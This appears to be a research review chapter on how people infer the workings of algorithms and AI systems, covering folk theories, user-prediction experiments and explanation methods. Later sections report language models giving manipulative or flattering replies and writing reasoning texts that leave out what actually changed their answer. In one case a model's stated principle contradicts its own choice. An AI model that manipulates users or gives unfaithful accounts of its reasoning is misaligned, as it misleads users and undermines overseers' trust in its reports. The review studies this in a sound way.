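Folk theories can be useful without being correct. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton. Some people think of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is roughly right, while others wrongly think of it as a valve that lets in more heat the further they turn it. Yet people with the valve theory sometimes managed their heating better and used less energy.

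The personal engagement theory may help users change their feeds even if they don't know how much weight Facebook gives to a like. A woman who wants to see more of her cousin's posts, for example, can visit the cousin's page and like a few things. When asked how they would change their feeds, participants in the 2016 study relied on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it. The other theories may still have helped people make sense of their feeds.

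A wrong theory can also lead users to remove friends from their feeds for something the software did. Eslami and colleagues mention users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the software had filled their feeds with those pictures because other people liked them.

Users learn more when they pool their observations. In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped pictures for the feed seemed to prefer white faces. They posted pictures containing one Black and one white face and compared the results. Twitter then ran its own test and found a 4 percent difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8 percent difference in favour of women. The users had found a real effect, but the most widely shared examples greatly exaggerated it because people were more likely to share striking crops than unremarkable ones. Twitter stopped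 cropping most pictures automatically.

Pooling also lets users act together. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) cites research by Zhao (2025) on Chinese social media users who developed theories about visibility across several platforms and used them to coordinate efforts to boost posts. Success wouldn't show which part of a theory was true, because people acting on a theory often do several things at once.

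### Theories about chatbots

Chatbot users now develop folk theories too. In December 2023, many complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model for about a month. Some users proposed that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. One developer told the model that it was either May or December and got slightly shorter answers for December, but others couldn't reproduce the result. The theory was unusually easy to test because anyone could change the date and keep everything else the same, whereas a Facebook user can't rerun a feed with one friend's likes removed.

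Users also have theories about chatbots' motives. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people react to manipulative replies from language models. Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them when it gave flattering or authoritative answers, while others explained similar answers differently. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Like the early studies of feeds, the paper provides evidence about what people believe but doesn't establish whether any model was trying to persuade them.

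*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust a chatbot's answers more when it sometimes refuses to answer, which they might take as a sign that it is being careful. Each of the 599 participants judged 18 exchanges. Depending on their group, the system never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, with or without an explanation. People who had seen refusals didn't rate the system's other answers as any more accurate. They were also less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

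The participants were right not to infer caution. The researchers had prepared the refusals in advance, along with explanations such as a lack of relevant information, so none reflected what a system did or didn't know. Testing whether users would recognise real caution would require a system whose refusals depended on its chance of being wrong.

Some refusals are less visible. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out details that could do harm. A user who gets such an answer may conclude that the chatbot lacks those details, much as Facebook users in 2013 concluded that their friends had stopped posting.

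## How well do people do when the true reason is known?

Researchers who build a system themselves can check observers' answers against the truth, which people who interview Facebook or TikTok users cannot do. Accuracy in these experiments has varied widely. People predicted a robot's path correctly in 86 percent of the easiest cases, but fewer than half of a group of graduate students noticed that an image classifier was relying on snow.

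### Recognising how a car drives

Huang and colleagues tested whether people could learn the driving style of a simulated car. The car's objective was a weighted sum of five quantities, including its distance from other traffic, its acceleration and how much it turned. The researchers chose weights that let it drive fairly close to other cars. In the main experiment, 191 people watched examples of the car on a three-lane motorway with one other vehicle. The researchers excluded 30 who failed an attention check. The rest then saw six new situations with four possible paths for each, picked the path they thought best matched the car's style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

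Huang and colleagues scored each answer by its confidence rating, counted as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. Someone who guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 4 would average 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 4 = −2. The score doesn't show how often people were right, because a group could score higher either by choosing more correct paths or by being less sure of its wrong ones.

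The number of examples people saw made almost no difference to their scores (a correlation of 0.03), but what the examples showed mattered much more. In each kind of situation, the simulated car made one of two manoeuvres, such as cutting in ahead of another car or merging behind it, depending on the traffic. People did well on a manoeuvre if they had already seen an example of it. If they had seen only the other manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither, apparently because they assumed the car always made the one they had seen.

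To measure this, the researchers counted the examples of the manoeuvre being tested. If there were none, they counted the examples of the opposite manoeuvre as a negative number. The correlation between this count and people's scores was 0.83. But the researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation would probably be lower in new data.

In a further experiment, the researchers showed new participants at least one example of every manoeuvre. These participants did better than people who had seen random traffic situations, but only when the researchers had also chosen the examples using their best model of how people learn. Even then, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). When the researchers picked the examples of each manoeuvre at random, the improvement was too small to be reliable.

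In the same experiment, a program that reasoned exactly, like the theory's perfect observer, needed only one example to identify the car's objective, because every other candidate objective would have produced a slightly different path. People who saw only that example did poorly. The most successful method of choosing examples assumed that people can't tell similar paths apart, and so don't rule out an objective that would have produced a path close to the one they saw.

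### Working out what a robot values

Producing a system's choice is harder than recognising it among four options. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked 216 people to predict a robot's whole path in three simple grid games. In one, the robot delivers a package. It loses 1 point for each move and 3 for mud, and gains 3.5 for a recharging station. Participants knew which features affected the robot's reward but had to work out the amounts from five to seven demonstrations in each game. The researchers replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

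Participants then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts per game. They found the best path in 86 percent of the easy layouts, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Random moves would almost never produce the best path. Always taking the shortest route would be a better baseline, but the researchers don't report how often that would succeed.

The difference in results between easy and hard layouts indicates what people had learned. Suppose the robot's penalty for crossing mud is equal to three moves, and it adds two moves to its route to avoid some mud. An observer can conclude that the penalty is at least two moves, but not how much higher it is. She will then correctly predict that the robot will make any other two-move detour. If the only detour adds four moves, the robot will drive through the mud, but she will predict this only if she has worked out that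 the penalty is less than four moves. Someone who knew only whether each feature was good or bad for the robot would usually get the easy layouts right, so the 40 percent is a better measure of how well people had inferred the objective.

Participants' mistakes were often systematic. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, examined wrong answers from an earlier experiment with similar games. In one layout, two paths made up most of the wrong answers, and both cut through mud that the robot would have avoided. Narayan's explanation is that people thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two moves. If so, they knew the robot was penalized for mud but underestimated the penalty.

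Demonstrations that contradict what people expect can correct such mistakes, but they can also cause others. Lee and colleagues showed some participants demonstrations chosen to differ as much as possible from what an observer would predict. For example, the robot might drive through mud after making a detour in an earlier demonstration. These demonstrations raised accuracy on hard layouts from 37 to 44 percent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 percent.

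Correcting people's predictions worked better. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), one group of 68 people only watched demonstrations. A second group also took practice tests and saw the right path whenever they made a mistake. A third group got the same tests and corrections, then extra demonstrations and tests on whatever they had misunderstood. The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

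The researchers scored each person's final predictions by how much reward the robot would have lost by following them. The average loss was 0.42 for people who had only watched, 0.29 for those who had practice tests, and 0.24 for those who also had the extra teaching. Only the difference between 0.42 and 0.24 was statistically reliable, and it came mostly from the harder of the two games.

The three groups did not differ reliably in how well they thought they understood the robot. People who had only watched it felt they understood it about as well as people who predicted it much better. People did report less understanding in the harder game, and participants in the 2022 experiment were less confident about harder layouts (a correlation of −0.36). They seem to have had some sense of which predictions were difficult, but little idea how much better they could have understood the robot.

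How people think about the robot may also affect how well they predict it. Narayan asked 25 people to explain their predictions in writing. The 15 who wrote mainly about the costs of different features and the trade-offs between them generally predicted the robot best. Others mostly restated the goal, copied earlier demonstrations or said how confused they were. These comparison groups were tiny, and only two people mainly copied. Someone who has already worked out the costs will also find it easier to write about them, so the result doesn't establish that thinking about costs would help everyone else.

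An observer can judge a system's performance accurately without having inferred its objective. In a study by Hilpert and colleagues, viewers followed two robots' learning well, but they had read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards beforehand. Some still attributed additional goals to the robots. One thought the robot pushing medicine was trying to "safely place it across the table for the patient", though its reward had no separate term for safety. The researchers sorted such answers by type but did not score them for accuracy.

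### Spotting the feature that a classifier uses

Lee and colleagues told their participants which features mattered, but people judging an image classifier usually have to think of the feature themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

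The researchers showed ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Three evaluators then judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background. Twelve students (44 percent) had, and ten trusted the classifier.

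The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the parts of each picture that had most influenced the classifier's answer. This time 25 of the 27 mentioned snow, and only three trusted the classifier. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without the explanations, so some students might have thought of snow just from a second look, but this is unlikely to account for most of the increase.

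Even without the explanations, the classifier's ten answers were strong evidence that it relied on snow, because snow alone predicts all of them. If the classifier had relied on the animals' appearance and made two mistakes at random, the chance of both falling on the two photographs with unusual backgrounds would have been 1 in 45. An observer who initially gave snow a 10 percent chance of being the reason, and the animals' appearance 90 percent, should have raised snow to about 83 percent by Bayes' rule.

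But students can't use Bayes' rule to weigh snow as an explanation if they never think of it. Twelve students had the right idea, but fewer may have been convinced of it, because all the students also speculated about other patterns. There is also no simple chance level to compare the result with, because the students could name any feature.

Experts have missed similar flaws in classifiers that nobody designed to be bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another program to sort online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It relied partly on details such as message headers and authors' names, and it sorted 94 percent of its test posts correctly but only 57 percent of websites about the same two subjects. The test posts came from the same collection as the training posts and contained the same clues, so nobody could tell from the high score what the program was using.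 Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people looked at many mistakes on this collection without noticing the problem, and they say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same flaw.

### Noticing racial bias

Observers sometimes see the data a system learned from as well as its outputs. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested which of the two makes people notice bias. They created 12 versions of a prototype that recognised facial expressions and showed them to 769 people across three experiments. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes what the participants saw. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third compared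 these sets with their opposites and with a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most said they noticed no bias, even when race and emotion were clearly linked in the training photographs. They generally began to notice bias when they saw the system's outputs, for example when it misread Black people's expressions but read white people's well. Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias from the training photographs, mainly when the unhappy faces were all Black.

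Someone who sees that a system misreads Black faces may not know why. She might blame poor lighting or the programmers' prejudices. Someone else might notice that all the sad faces are Black but not realise that the system will learn this pattern. The question about equal treatment can't distinguish this person from someone who never looked closely at the photographs. The experiments therefore show that people often fail to connect training data with a system's likely behaviour, but not how many of them missed the pattern in the photographs.

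People do sometimes take training data into account. In *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, signs of racial diversity in the training data led participants to expect a fairer system and to trust it more. Signs of diversity among the people who labelled the data had the same effect. This may be because responding to a sign of diversity is easier than discovering a pattern in a set of photographs.

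### Testing an AI's taste in photographs

In *Understanding How People Reason about Aesthetic Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence*, Oh and colleagues (2020) let people submit their own photographs to a program that scored them for beauty on a ten-point scale. The students in the wolf experiment couldn't submit their own. The 18 participants were six AI specialists, six photographers and six people with neither background. They took photographs or chose them from an album, and guessed each score before seeing it.

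Many participants ran small experiments. One photographed the same object from further away and concluded that size didn't matter. Another removed the colour from a picture of macaroons to see whether the score would fall. Most of them found that a single bright object against a black background scored about 8.

Participants' guesses improved by about 0.05 points with each attempt, or roughly 0.7 points over the average session of 14 attempts. Some of this improvement may have come from choosing photographs similar to ones the program had already scored. On average, the guesses were still about two points off. Someone who always guessed 4.5 would have been about as far off on the album's photographs, which were evenly divided among the levels from 1 to 8. This comparison is rough because participants took many photographs themselves and didn't know how the album's scores were distributed.

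Knowing about AI didn't help. The AI specialists' guesses were off by 2.14 points on average and the photographers' by 1.84, a difference too small to be reliable. The specialists also found the scores much harder to interpret than the photographers did. The program had learned from amateur photographers' ratings of pictures, so knowing what makes a good photograph may have been at least as useful as knowing how a neural network works.

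### Predicting where a language model will fail

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a language model answer one question predict whether it will get another right. The study tested simulatability, since participants did not have to explain why the model succeeded or failed.

Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. They use the term *human generalisation function* for how people form expectations about one answer after seeing another.

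People didn't change their estimates for most randomly paired questions, but they revised them more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. A statistical model of their judgements predicted a revision in 46 percent of random pairs when the first answer was wrong and 32 percent when it was right.

People form expectations about language models much as they do about one another. Someone who can answer university physics questions can presumably do simple arithmetic, but may know nothing about Japanese literature. Language models don't always follow this pattern. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered an economics question correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly answered a question about which positions football players held after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong.

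Vafa and colleagues show that, because of such failures, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics. Its user realises this, gives it only arithmetic, and gets the right answer every time. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve a hard problem and assumes it can do all three. If she gives it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it can answer every question the first model can.

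The researchers tested whether this happens with real models. They used their statistical model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models after seeing one answer, then compared these expectations with the models' actual answers. They scored the match from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a user who needs to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379. Someone who always said "50 percent" would score 0.5 in both cases.

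The reversal is modest. With such heavy weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people would be about the questions that a model gets wrong, so GPT-4 gets hardly any credit for getting fewer questions wrong. The eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers estimated them from 500 pairs of questions. GPT-4 still had the highest score when the user needed to be 90 percent sure.

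The low scores of all eight models are more informative than their ranking. They imply that when a model got a question wrong, people would have put its chance of answering correctly at just over 60 percent. Seeing one earlier answer therefore did little to help people anticipate a failure. Real users see many answers, which may give them a better idea of what a model can't do. Current models are also much more capable than these eight, and people's expectations may have changed with experience.

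### What made people accurate

The evidence is strongest for correcting people's predictions, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups with the same typical amount of practice. Seeing the system in every kind of situation probably helps too, but the evidence is mainly a pattern that Huang and colleagues found after the fact. Trying one change at a time was associated with better guesses about photographs, but there was no comparison group that couldn't experiment.

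Knowing in advance which features might matter probably helps a lot. The people predicting robots knew this and the students looking at wolves didn't, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to compare their results directly. Technical training did not guarantee success in either the wolf or the photograph experiment.

| Study | Task | Sample | Chance or baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
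| Huang and colleagues | Pick a car's path from four options | 161 people in the main experiment | 25% correct | Correlation with score: 0.03 for number of examples, 0.83 for helpful examples |
| Lee and colleagues | Predict a robot's best path | 212 people after exclusions | Near zero for random moves | 86% correct on easy layouts, 71% on medium, 40% on hard |
| *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* | Predict a robot's path after different kinds of teaching | 204 people | Loss of 0.42 after demonstrations alone | Loss of 0.24 with tests, corrections and extra teaching |
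| Hilpert and colleagues | Estimate how much a robot has learned | 34 people | None given | Estimates rose with real performance |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Say how a classifier tells wolves from huskies | 27 students | No fixed level | 12 mentioned snow from answers alone, 25 after explanations |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge whether a face-reading system treats races equally | 769 people | No fixed level | Most saw no bias in training data; biased outputs were more noticeable |
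| Oh and colleagues | Guess an AI's score for a photograph | 18 people, 256 guesses | About 2 points off for always guessing 4.5 on album pictures | About 2 points off, improving by 0.05 per attempt |
| Vafa and colleagues | Predict whether a language model will answer correctly | 18,972 judgements, used to estimate expectations | 0.5 for always saying "50 percent" | For GPT-4, 0.569 with equal weights and 0.379 with errors weighted 99 to 1 |

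## Do explanations and reasoning texts make the inference more accurate?

The students judging the wolf classifier did much better once they saw which parts of each picture had influenced its answers. Other explanations have helped far less, partly because the word "explanation" covers very different things. A company might explain Dana's place on the shortlist to its recruiter by listing feature weights, such as 20 points for the rowing club and 3 for auditing. It might instead show similar examples, such as the four past hires whose applications most resemble hers. If the program is a language model, the explanation might be the model's own statement of why it chose her.

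LIME, a common method for finding feature weights, feeds a system many altered versions of one input and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights therefore summarise tests that the recruiter could in principle have run herself. Similar examples can describe the mechanism directly if the system works by comparing new cases with stored ones. A model's statement about itself is another output, and the recruiter still has to judge whether it is true.

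### Predicting with and without explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations improve people's predictions. They asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the answers of neural networks. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year.

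In the *forward test*, a student studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new cases. The student then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the *counterfactual test*, the student saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the cases students saw, so they could not succeed just by working out the right answer. Without explanations, students predicted correctly about 63 percent of the time for reviews and 71 percent for incomes.

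Of the five kinds of explanation, only two produced a clear gain. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points. Showing the most similar stored example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points, for a model that did work by comparing cases. Combining several kinds of explanation had no reliable effect. Both gains are uncertain, with margins of error of about 9 points either way. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and if no explanation helped, on average one would still pass the usual statistical threshold by luck. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may also have contributed.

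An explanation can be correct but of little use for predicting a model's other answers. One model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained that the word "bittersweet" made a positive rating very likely. The students had to predict the model's rating of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The explanation gave them no basis for predicting how the model would rate a review without the word "bittersweet".

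The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the altered case right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. The combined explanations were among the most highly rated, though they didn't reliably help. A student may reasonably rate "bittersweet" highly as an explanation of the original answer, because it is short and plausible, and discover its limits only when the altered case omits the word.

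### Preferring the less useful explanation

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that people can prefer an explanation that makes them worse at catching errors. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, recommended an answer and explained it by either showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63 percent of the time when shown similar meals and 48 percent when shown ingredients. Yet 63 percent of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 percent trusted it more.

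Another 183 people saw the same meals along with the true answers and had to predict what the AI would decide. They were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62 percent preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preferences reversed because someone predicting an AI's decision has to study its explanations, whereas someone judging a meal can skip them and accept the recommendation. If so, tests that ask people to predict an AI's decisions may overstate how much explanations help people who have other work to do.

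Explanations improved people's judgements of the meals overall. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendations alone and 74 percent with explanations too. But anyone who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanations would have been right 75 percent of the time.

Experts can misuse explanations too. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, data scientists who used explanation tools to look for problems in models and data often trusted the tools too much and explained away suspicious results. For instance, if a tool shows that a model for predicting income gives odd weight to one age, it is easy to think of a reason why people of that age might earn more, and harder to suspect an error in the data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the 2020 study did not measure the usefulness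 of each kind of explanation separately, so it can't show which kinds contributed most to these mistakes.

### Felt and actual understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*. People think they understand how everyday devices work, but they lower their estimate when asked to explain the workings in detail. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner looked for the same illusion about decisions. They asked about 400 people how well they understood how a recruiter or an algorithm evaluates job applicants from video interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.92 for the recruiter and 4.15 for the algorithm. Among people who first had to explain the process, the averages were 3.74 for the recruiter and 2.94 for the algorithm.

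The same thing happened with judges assessing defendants and radiologists reading scans. People initially felt that they understood the human much better than the algorithm, but most of this difference disappeared when they had to explain. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. The correlations support this: how well people felt they understood their own way of assessing a defendant correlated more strongly with how well they felt they understood a judge (0.76) than an algorithm (0.48).

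These experiments measured only how well people felt they understood, so the lower ratings may not be the correct ones. Someone may know roughly what a recruiter looks for and be bad at explaining it. But the ratings differed by as much as two points depending only on whether people had just tried to explain, so they are poor evidence of what people know. The results also suggest that people may overestimate their understanding of a chatbot more than that of other software, if its humanlike way of talking leads them to project their own reasoning onto it. Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test this.

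### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation and pay little attention to its content. Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copier to let someone go ahead of them. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if they heard no reason, and 93 percent agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested real and empty explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Eight of the ten people with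 empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and two of those with none.

Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody did in the group without them. With groups of ten, a split as uneven as four to none would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. One of the empty explanations also had some content, as it claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad in the group with empty explanations all said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim.

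Other experiments found otherwise. When Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, fewer people followed an AI's advice if it came with bogus explanations (*My, my, how can I resist you?*). In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and people didn't trust a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation it came with. A bad explanation may therefore persuade people only when its flaws are hard to notice.

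People may also reject an explanation because it doesn't resemble human reasoning. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. If a system works well for reasons no person would use, an accurate explanation will make it look worse than it is.

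An accurate explanation can also make users doubt a theory they already have. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a working version of the mood meter that had moved at random in the earlier experiment. It added up the emotional associations of individual words, and one version coloured each word to show its effect, which revealed almost everything the program did. This helped people who had no idea how the meter worked, but people who already had a theory tended to fixate on the flaws the colouring exposed and lost confidence. Their loss of confidence may have been justified, because the meter accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's moods, and a confident user had probably been overestimating its accuracy.

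### Which sentence mattered?

Many language models now write a *reasoning text*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like someone working through a problem, so readers can easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

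Levy and colleagues used 30 reasoning texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving 15 school arithmetic problems. To test whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. They removed randomness from the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as influence, and a rating of 8 or more as no influence. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

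Eighty people with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. Each question asked which one of four sentences in an AI's reasoning text had influenced a later sentence. As a hint, participants saw how the later sentence would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They were right 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. Education, a scientific background, familiarity with reasoning texts and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

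Agreement among readers was not a good sign that they were right. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was correct on ten. This is 40 percent, though the paper's abstract gives 42. Random guesses would get at least ten of the 25 right about 7 percent of the time.

Participants scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 percent on Qwen3's, which is below chance. The difference may partly reflect which questions were used, because all 4,000 answers concerned the same 50 questions, and a few misleading ones could lower a model's score considerably.

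Whether the test is fair to readers depends on what they are trying to learn. In one problem, about a man called James who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Someone following the argument would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint. But the problem also gave the length, so the model could still find it there after that sentence was deleted. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that was deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deletion therefore shows whether the model needed a particular sentence, not whether it used the information in it. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model would fail if both were deleted.

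The measure also counts changes that don't affect the solution. In another problem, deleting a sentence turned "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" into a sentence beginning "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which starts the same calculation in a different way. If the model was almost equally likely to write either sentence, a trivial deletion could change which one it wrote. A reader could understand how the text reaches its final answer and still fail to predict such changes.

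On the other hand, the instructions explained exactly what "influence" meant, and participants earned more money for good scores. The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell from reading which deletions will change a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its final answer. Researchers could test that more fairly by deleting or altering a sentence, letting the model finish, and asking readers whether the answer would change. They could also correct readers after each question, since corrections helped people predict robots' behavior.

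### Whether the text names what drove the answer

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes this from merely sounding convincing. One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to the question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question mentions that a professor favours C. If its reasoning text argues for C without mentioning the professor, the text has left out what changed the answer.

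Researchers have used such tests since 2023, and the titles of two resulting papers include the claim that models "don't always say what they think". But the tests work only if the cue changes the answer, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less often with newer models. When a model ignores the professor, researchers have nothing to check, so its good behaviour on this test is little evidence of whether its other explanations are complete.

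*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of a system's explanations of its own answers depended heavily on the system and the task, and concluded that people can't generally trust such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanation, like its answer, may change on a rerun, so a single run can't show whether it is faithful. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, in which case the request has changed the behaviour the user wanted to understand.

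### Whether a model's explanations help people predict it

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations, even if incomplete, help people predict what it will do. In the study, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, with and without its explanation. They were right 63.4 percent of the time with explanations and 61.4 percent without, a difference of about 14 predictions in 700, which is too small to rule out chance. Explanations raised their average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

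Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but misled people when they contained a striking but irrelevant detail. One volunteer predicted the model's answer correctly without an explanation. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Experiments that use language models as the predictors have found larger gains. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the start of 2026. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would say about a patient who differed in one or two details. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit of an explanation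 as the share of prediction errors it removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent removes a third of the errors, because the error rate falls from 30 to 20 percent. The result was similar when the predictors read reasoning texts instead of the explanations written for users.

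People may benefit less than these predictors do. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 30 points on average, but raised the volunteers' accuracy by only 2 points. Part of the models' gain may have come from a greater willingness to guess. On the questions the volunteers answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time.

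An explanation can also be useful without coming from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the replacements removed 31.7 percent of the errors, while the models' own explanations removed 35.9 percent. The difference was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points in the four other model families. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually suggest heart disease. The models' own explanations had a small advantage in every family, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

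Much of the benefit of reasoning texts also comes from the information they contain about the task. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three small models would answer questions about encyclopedia passages. Reasoning texts raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But Llama 3's reasoning texts added 24 points when the predictor was predicting Llama 3's answers and still added 18 on average when it was predicting the other two models' answers. One text included the fact that a passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which was almost enough to predict how any competent model would answer a question about when that office was founded.

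Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6 percent of the predictors' errors, compared with 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes. Between 6 and 9 percent of the explanations from the larger models, and about 15 percent from the smallest, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

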